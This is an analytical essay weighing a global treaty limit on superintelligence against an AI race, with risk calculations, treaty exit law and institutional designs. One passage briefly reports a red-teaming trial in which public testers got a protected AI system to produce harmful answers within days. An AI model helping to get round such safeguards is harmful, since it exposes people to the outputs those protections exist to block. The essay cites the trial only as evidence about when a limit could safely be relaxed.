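| Risk from racing (r0) | v = 0 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 |
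|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 3% | 6% | 31% |
| 10% | 8% | 9% | 16% | 82% |
| 25% | 23% | 26% | 47% | Limit always better |

Changing v from 0 to 0.1 makes little difference, so people who think a stagnant world would be nearly worthless don't need to agree on an exact value. Their disagreement with people who put v at 0.9 matters much more. If v were −1, meaning that the stagnant world was as bad as a good future is good, the break-even point with r0 at 10 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent.

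Expert opinion gives some support for setting r0 at 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But these estimates combine the risk from racing with the risk that would remain if everyone were careful.

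A figure for s is even harder to find. Caplan guesses that the probability of a totalitarian world government lasting a thousand years is between 0.1 and 25 per cent, depending on how far countries unite. This range includes values on both sides of the 9 per cent threshold. An AI treaty that left governments independent would be far from complete unification, but it could cause stagnation even without tyranny.

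### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that nothing is lost if a limit eventually ends. This is nearly right for Bostrom, who counts a delay of even several million years as "brief" beside the whole future, but not for people alive now. About 60 million people die each year, so if a limit delayed major medical advances by thirty years, they would come too late for many of the nearly two billion people who would die in that time. If delay reduced the value of a good future by 5 per cent, the break-even point for s, with r0 at 10 per cent and v at 0.1, would fall from 9 to below 4 per cent. If the reduction were more than about 8 per cent, the limit would be worse than racing even with no risk of stagnation.

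A limit can also collapse. If the world then returns to the race it would have had anyway, the break-even point does not change, because the limit has neither helped nor harmed. But a collapse might leave the world in a more dangerous race, with secret projects under way and little time to react. If a limit has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, and the race afterwards carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster instead of 10, the break-even point falls to about 3 per cent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

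The calculation also omits the risk that racing could lead to a permanent tyranny, for example if the winner uses superintelligence to rule everyone else. Including this risk favours the limit. If the chance of tyranny is 5 per cent when racing avoids disaster, and a tyranny is worth as little as a stagnant world, the break-even value of s rises from 9 to about 14 per cent.

The MIRI position differs most from its critics' here, because Scher and colleagues think racing is more likely than their treaty to end in authoritarian rule. If racing is at least as likely as the limit to end in permanent tyranny or stagnation, and more likely to end in extinction, the limit is better whatever the value of v, at least before counting delays and failures. Their case therefore depends heavily on this comparison. Their view of racing is plausible if one company wins outright, but less plausible if several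 countries stay close together, since each could prevent the others from dominating.

Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable in itself, because governments strictly control much smaller dangers in fields such as nuclear power. This is a good reason to look for an alternative to racing, but it does not show that any particular alternative is safer. A treaty with a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent stagnation might be unacceptable for the same reason.

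### Why slower growth can prolong a dangerous period

The calculation also assumes that a stagnant world is safe from other disasters. A stagnant world that still had nuclear weapons or the means to engineer viruses would not be safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that slowing technology in general can therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also argued that the United States should race, start with a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in each period, which depends on the level of technology. The total danger is the sum of this hazard over the time humanity spends at each level. Faster progress may bring a more dangerous level sooner, but it also gets humanity through that level sooner.

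Suppose a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year and lasts until people invent enough protection to end it. Humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving if that takes a hundred years, and about 90 per cent if progress is twice as fast. If progress stops partway, the risk continues each year, and the chance of surviving another thousand years is about 14 per cent. Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

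The argument requires technology to make the world safe eventually, and quickly enough for the total risk to stay finite. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest a reason that risk may fall, without simply assuming that new inventions will be safer than old ones. Risk may follow a "Kuznets curve", first rising and then falling as a society grows richer, as the economist Simon Kuznets thought inequality did. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs what they produce. As it grows richer, it gains less from additional consumption and has more to lose, so it gives up more for safety.

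*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that standard economic models predict that societies will give safety growing priority, and that these models seem consistent with the data. But societies have mostly learned about safety from accidents they survived. Ord points out in his interview with Andy Fitch about *The Precipice* that an existential catastrophe would leave no opportunity to learn from it.

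The benefit of faster growth may also be modest. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the current risk is 0.1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving all the dangers it creates. Gaining ten years of technological progress at once raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on where the danger comes from. So far, it has come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, which they call state risk. Transition risk comes from developing something new. Imagine ten experiments that each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. The total risk is about 10 per cent whether scientists carry them out over ten years or a hundred, but it falls to about 5 per cent if they stop after five experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that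 complete stagnation is safest if all the danger is transition risk. In some of their models, faster progress can still be safer than slower progress, because it prompts people to take more precautions while the experiments are under way.

The distinction matters for AI because an uncontrollable superintelligence would be mainly a transition risk. Fitch summarises Ord's advice as dealing with state risks as fast as possible and managing transition risks more patiently. On that advice, a government should hurry to protect people from existing weapons but take its time over superintelligence. But if advanced AI could end the other dangers, delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a thirty-year limit adds about 3 percentage points to r1, which lowers the break-even value of s from 9 to about 6 per cent.

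Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is also about speeding up technology as a whole. They say that promoting vaccines while discouraging techniques for engineering viruses may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. Regulating dangerous technologies fits their model, in which one of the main benefits of growth is that strict regulation arrives sooner. A limit on advanced AI that left other research free would therefore be compatible with much of their argument, but a world government that stopped innovation in every field would not be.

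The model also assumes that governments balance consumption and safety sensibly, at least eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think present policy is far from this ideal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a related problem. If developers fix an advanced AI's values before anyone realises that growth is increasing the danger, the AI may underestimate the risk and nobody may take the necessary precautions, in which case greater wealth would come too late to help.

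In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier economic models for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a strong objection to permanent stagnation as a way of avoiding disaster. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a stagnant civilisation would last about a thousand years on average, far short of the billion years in Bostrom's calculation.

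### Thiel and the danger that fewer people fear

Peter Thiel also thinks stopping would be more dangerous than continuing, but for political and religious reasons. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he compared the danger of Armageddon, by which he meant destruction by war or technology, with that of the Antichrist, a false saviour in Christian prophecy. He used the Antichrist to stand for a world state that comes to power by promising "peace and safety". He said people should worry about both dangers, but much more about the world state, because hardly anyone worries about it.

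Thiel believes that fear of destruction explains how a world state could win support. After 1945, supporters of world government presented the choice as "one world or none". Thiel objects that this choice makes a world state look like the only way to survive, whereas describing both outcomes as evils encourages people to look for a third. He expects a world state to have high taxes and leave people nowhere to flee. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, it might have to monitor every keystroke. He also expects a society without growth to become autocratic, because people could gain only at one another's expense.

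Thiel has since developed these ideas in lectures. He gave four in San Francisco in 2025, then took the series to Paris and Rome in early 2026. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that he portrayed a modern Antichrist as an opponent of technology who wants to end all science. He saw the United States as the most likely centre of both a world state and resistance to it. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Thiel presented AI regulation as a step towards one world government in Nashville that autumn.

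Neglect of a danger is a good reason to study it, but does not make the danger more likely or more harmful. Thiel could reply that people who do not fear a world state will not resist one, which would raise s. But there is plenty of resistance so far, since the American and Chinese governments have rejected even a slowdown in AI.

Thiel is also wrong to suggest that people who worry about technology have ignored stagnation. In the San Francisco lectures, he named Bostrom among those who argue for world government to stop science. Bostrom argued that effective global governance could protect civilisation from some inventions, but long before the lectures he had also listed a regime that blocks technology as an existential catastrophe. They differ mainly over how likely each danger is and whether a strong government could avoid both.

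Thiel's own interests are a reason for caution, though they don't refute him. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, and Tuddenham notes that critics have observed that Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses.

### Mokyr's knife edge

Mokyr argued in a 1993 essay in Reason that too little competition between states may lead to stagnation and too much to catastrophe. The growing hostility between European powers after 1870 encouraged inventors who wanted to strengthen their countries. One was Fritz Haber, the German chemist who found a way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. His process made cheap fertiliser possible, but it also supplied German explosives factories during the First World War. Haber also directed Germany's first large poison gas attack in that war.

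Peace can help innovation too. Mokyr observes that after France and Germany stopped fighting, they could turn their ingenuity to civilian purposes, with remarkable effects on living standards. If he is right, an agreement that reduced military rivalry could benefit inventors as long as each country kept its own laws. The break-even calculation leaves out agreements like this because it considers only two cases, a race and a single global limit.

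Mokyr gives no probabilities, and his historical examples can't be used to estimate them for superintelligence. The world wars ended the competition he admired, but survivors could begin again. A balance between rivals that occasionally fails may be tolerable when people can recover from the losses, but it is much less tolerable when a single failure could kill everyone.

### Whether stagnation is easier to reverse

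Humanity cannot recover from extinction, but people in a stagnant world might one day start innovating again, which seems to favour caution. Bostrom similarly argues that humanity does not yet know which futures are best, so it should preserve its ability to learn and choose. A pause preserves that ability if later generations can end it.

But stagnation from which humanity recovers is not permanent. The possibility of recovery therefore makes permanent stagnation less likely, but doesn't make it any less bad. How much less likely depends on how soon a closed world would reopen. In the earlier model, the chance that a fatal disaster ends a closed world before it reopens is d/(b + d), where b is the rate of reopening and d is the rate of fatal disasters, both per century.

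Suppose that a limit on AI has a 30 per cent chance of closing the whole world to innovation for some period, and that a closed world has a 1 per cent chance of ending each century (d). Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 10 per cent with racing (r0) and 2 per cent with the limit (r1). If a world that reopens counts as fully successful and one that ends first counts as worthless, the limit is better than racing as long as closed periods would last less than about 3,700 years on average. The rough estimates from the history of states were 400 to 2,000 years, so the limit is better on these assumptions.

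Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations would still judge four centuries of tyranny by how people fared during it, however well things went afterwards. The historical estimates may also be far too low for a regime that used advanced AI to preserve itself. If b were close to zero, even a modest chance of closure could outweigh the risk from racing. Ord warns in his interview with Fitch that institutions built on the principle that humanity must never fail might overreach without anyone recognising it, and so reduce humanity's potential in a different way.

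Bostrom expects that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely it is to end, but it could end in collapse or extinction as well as in new progress. If it ended in collapse or extinction, the world would have lost its chance to recover from stagnation, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner fear.

Not every disaster from racing would be irreversible either. Bostrom thinks people would probably rebuild civilisation eventually, even if a nuclear war destroyed it. If humanity would recover from half of the disasters counted in r0 and r1, these risks would fall to 5 and 1 per cent, and the break-even value of s at v = 0.1 would fall from about 9 to 4.5 per cent. The greater reversibility of stagnation is therefore a better argument for limiting a superintelligence that could kill everyone than for a world government meant to prevent ordinary wars.

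## Whether a global limit can keep a way out

If states could leave a global limit on AI, an overcautious limit would be less likely to cause permanent stagnation. But the same exit clause would let a reckless state leave even if the limit was necessary.

### The exit dilemma

One willing country was enough to revive research on psychedelics, and that research put nobody abroad at risk. But a country that withdrew from a global limit on superintelligence might endanger everyone.

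Suppose ten states have agreed to a limit and each decides independently whether to leave. Each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving if the limit is still needed, because it misjudges the danger or hopes to get ahead, and a 30 per cent chance if the limit is no longer needed. The chance that at least one leaves is then 40 per cent if the limit is still needed and 97 per cent if it is not. The table shows how these chances change if the limit ends only when several members ask to end it.

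| Members who must ask | Chance that an unnecessary limit ends | Chance that a necessary limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 40% |
| 2 | 85% | 9% |
| 3 | 62% | 1% |
| 5 | 15% | almost 0% |

If three members had to ask, a necessary limit would be fairly safe and an unnecessary one would still be more likely than not to end. These probabilities are invented, and the rule works this well only if states judge the danger independently. Someone would also have to stop a single state from leaving on its own.

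The possibility of exit also affects how much states agree to at the start. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models governments that are uncertain about their own future politics. In the model, being able to leave lowers the best level of initial cooperation, and the best agreement always leaves some chance that a member will leave. That chance may be acceptable in an economic agreement, but not in a limit that could fail if one member left.

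### What treaty law allows

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for leaving a treaty. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, discusses some of them in his study of how an AI agreement might end. Under Article 54, a state can leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

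Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks an AI agreement would probably meet these conditions if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because anyone drafting such an agreement would foresee this danger. The International Court of Justice has also interpreted the rule narrowly. In 1997, it refused to let Hungary use the rule to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube, even though communism had collapsed since Hungary signed it.

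An AI treaty with no exit clause would leave its members with few lawful ways out. The United Nations Charter has no such clause, but most treaties that limit weapons or pollution have one.

### Leaving with notice

None of the eight treaty regimes in Finke's survey includes criteria for ending the treaty as a whole, but all of them let a member withdraw.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
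|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, though many members do not accept that it has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody |
| Ozone agreements (1985 and 1987) | 1 year, after the first four years | Nobody |
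| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 1 year | Nobody |

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that long notice periods should discourage sudden opportunism, though little was known then about whether they affect which states join. A delay can also outlast the government that wanted to leave. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the exit took effect only on the day after the 2020 election. His successor rejoined, so the country was out for just 107 days. The country left again in January 2026, after Trump returned to office.

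Finke recommends that an AI agreement require only four months' notice of withdrawal. He assumes that NATO countries and China have signed it, and imagines a country outside it acquiring enough chips to match them and starting to build a data centre. Members would need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed, so it is short but not unusual.

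The calculation leaves little margin, because members would have to detect the project and give notice of withdrawal on the day construction began, and building times may fall. A short notice period also helps a member that wants to race, because the others would have only four months to change its mind or catch up. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI.

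Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked towards superintelligence, members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities. Leaving the treaty would therefore not free a state from the limit. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for these terms.

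This clause is a strong safeguard against a reckless small country but offers almost no protection against an overcautious regime. It would also be hard to enforce against the United States or China. The draft's commentary mentions that each could install switches to permanently shut down the other's chips, though the draft does not require this.

The danger of an exit clause depends partly on how early other states can detect preparations to use it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used, but that physical inspections could often replace them. For example, inspectors could leave cameras in a data centre to check that nobody removes chips.

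Leaving can also damage a state's relations with other countries. The political scientist Averell Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, argues that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. The risk of this damage might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant. A state can also stop cooperating without formally leaving, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

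### Expiry dates and review conferences

Instead of including an exit clause, states can agree to a treaty for a limited time, as Huysmans and Crombez note in their work on such clauses. When the treaty expires, every state is free to leave at the same time, so none has to leave alone. An expiry date also shifts the need for everyone's agreement from the states that want to end the treaty to those that want to keep it.

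Whether a limit survives a review can depend more on what happens by default than on what the governments think of the limit. Suppose two governments control a limit, and each has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to keep it when it comes up for review. If the limit expires unless both renew it, it has a 49 per cent chance of surviving. If it continues unless both agree to lift it, the chance is 91 per cent. If five governments must all agree instead, the chances are 17 per cent and 99.8 per cent.

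Any government could abuse an expiry date by demanding concessions in return for renewal. Finke adds that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, so a race might begin the day it ended. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that the limit will end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

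Review conferences let members object to a treaty but don't give them a way to leave it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held one every five years and have never amended the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, all members would meet every three years, but only the executive council could amend the agreement, and it could ignore the other members' recommendations. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council might never include any country other than the United States and China.

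### Conditions for raising the limit

Members could also agree in advance on what would justify a higher limit, which Finke calls a relaxation condition. He proposes four tests for one. It should be accurate, meaning that it is met when, and only when, AI development has become safe enough, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it. It should be verifiable, leaving no doubt about whether it has been met. It should preserve members' sovereignty, so that they still have a plausible way out if they change their minds. Finally, it should resemble conditions that worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The table gives his ratings.

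| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member may leave if something exceptional happens | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No recent incidents of harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Countries set up a joint worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
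| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but they show why the choice is hard. The most accurate condition, progress in safety research and readiness, has little precedent and no agreed measure. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. No tester succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public. A limit that depended on the first result would have risen too soon.

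Counting incidents is easier, but good behavior by today's systems may be little evidence of how more powerful ones will behave. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents deliberately. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting their restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI. There would also have to be a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI.

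The first two conditions address the reason for the limit, although someone would have to decide when researchers had solved enough problems and when experts agreed. The global project is a weaker condition, because if a particular state had to take part, it could keep the limit in place by refusing to join. Requiring all four conditions would make the limit hard to lift. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 24 per cent. Scher and colleagues say that leaders might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power, which could indefinitely delay lifting the limit.

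*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead proposes a system in which developers could continue by default. AI development above a threshold of computing power would face strict oversight, and a network of national safety institutes could pause a project if they found the risks unacceptable. An indecisive institute would not stop innovation, but it might let a dangerous project through, since nobody can yet reliably predict a new model's capabilities before developers train it.

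Finke recommends combining a time limit with conditions that members set later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

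Finke takes the idea from the ozone agreements. In 1985, governments committed mainly to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. For AI, he would impose the limits first and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

This plan protects against ossification better than the MIRI draft does, at least for the first few years, because the limit lapses if members cannot agree. But one reckless member could make it lapse by rejecting every proposal. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough, which would reduce this danger but give other members less control. Once members had accepted a set of conditions, the limit would no longer lapse automatically, and conditions that proved too strict could keep it in force for decades.

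### Confining global rules to cross-border harms

A limit that covers only one danger leaves innovators in other fields free to move. In *The Right Scope of Global Governance and Democracy Enhancement*, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik (2021) argues that binding global rules are justified in two cases. The first is global public goods, such as a stable climate, where a country pays the full cost of acting but shares the benefit with everyone. The second is "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, which help one country only by harming others, as when a country that controls the supply of a rare metal restricts exports to raise the price.

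Rodrik would leave most other policies to national governments, even if they affect foreigners or are mistakes. He thinks the European Union may be wrong to restrict genetically modified crops, but he also thinks an international body should not overrule it.

Rodrik was writing about economic policy, but his test can also apply to AI. A government that cared only about its own people would undervalue protection against an uncontrollable superintelligence, so this danger would justify a global rule. The effects of AI on a country's jobs or schools would not justify one, and neither would most decisions about reactors, crops or medicines.

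Anyone who can present a domestic problem as a global one can abuse the test. Rodrik warns that special interests can capture international rule-making as easily as national politics. Drug companies won stricter patent rules through trade agreements, and American banks influenced international banking standards. Large AI developers might similarly press for safety rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

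The ozone agreements are good evidence that narrow rules can last without removing many ways out. They restrict particular groups of chemicals, and no member has withdrawn. A limit on AI would be harder to keep narrow, because it would have to cover research as well as computing power.

When a policy's harm is mainly domestic, Rodrik would limit global rules to how countries make decisions, such as by requiring them to publish evidence and hear from the people affected. World Trade Organization rules already require scientific evidence for some health restrictions. In 1998, the organization's appeal judges found that Europe had not based its ban on hormone-treated beef on a proper risk assessment. Europe kept the ban, and the United States and Canada responded with tariffs. Countries can evidently keep their own policies under such rules, but doing so may be expensive.

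### Simple and modular institutions

Writing on Overcoming Bias, Hanson left open whether simple, modular global institutions could escape decay. For AI, a modular design might mean separate treaties on chips, training and research, so that members could end one and keep the others. Scher and colleagues expect that several agreements would probably cover the different parts of their plan, as with nuclear weapons.

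The nuclear example is encouraging because international inspectors still visit civilian nuclear facilities under other agreements, even though the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in 2026. But the example also shows how states could abuse a modular system. The nuclear powers let the limits on their own weapons lapse while still insisting that other countries not acquire any.

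The parts of an AI limit would depend on one another more closely. If members ended the ban on research, better algorithms would gradually make the limit on training useless. Members would have little real freedom to drop the research treaty if the other parts could not work without it.

### A few large blocs

Mokyr's compromise of a few large, competing blocs would preserve the most important way out, a jurisdiction that can make different laws. An inventor blocked in Europe could move to North America and find a large market there. But a few blocs could coordinate a ban more easily than dozens of states, and the strongest country in each bloc could impose its preferences on its neighbours.

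In Reason, Mokyr draws a parallel with Europe between 1850 and 1914, an inventive period that ended in the First World War. The example supports his claim that a few rivals can keep innovating, but not his hope that they will stay peaceful.

Blocs that each set their own AI rules could not prevent a dangerous superintelligence, because any one of them might build it. They could agree on a narrow limit and differ on everything else, but each would have to trust the others to keep to it. As in the stag hunt, a bloc that expected its rivals to leave the agreement would have a reason to leave first.

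### An authority that its members can switch off

A proposal published online in 2026 is meant to give a central authority enough power to stop an AI race while letting member states restrain that authority. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few monitored places and supervise all advanced AI research. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut the chips down with remote switches. The sites would be far from cities so that, as a last resort, a state could destroy them with missiles if someone seized control of the organisation.

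These powers protect members from a reckless or tyrannical authority but not from an overcautious one, because they let states stop AI development but do not let any state continue it alone. As the situation became more stable, states would regain control of some computing power, but only to run AI systems that the authority had developed, for uses it approved.

The low threshold would also make shutdowns common. If any three of ten members could stop a project and each had a 30 per cent chance of wanting to, the chance of a shutdown would be 62 per cent. A minority could threaten to use its switches unless it got unrelated concessions, and a missile strike on another country's chips could start a war.

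No institution like this exists. The proposal's main precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries began in 1952 to pool control of two industries essential to war. Member governments could restrain its executive, the High Authority. In 1959, for example, they refused to let it declare a crisis in the coal industry, which would have given it emergency powers.

The Community's treaty also had a fifty-year term and expired on schedule in 2002. The European Union's other institutions took over the Community's work, so its members did not go back to separate coal and steel policies. The six founders were neighbouring democracies, and none could have endangered the world by leaving.
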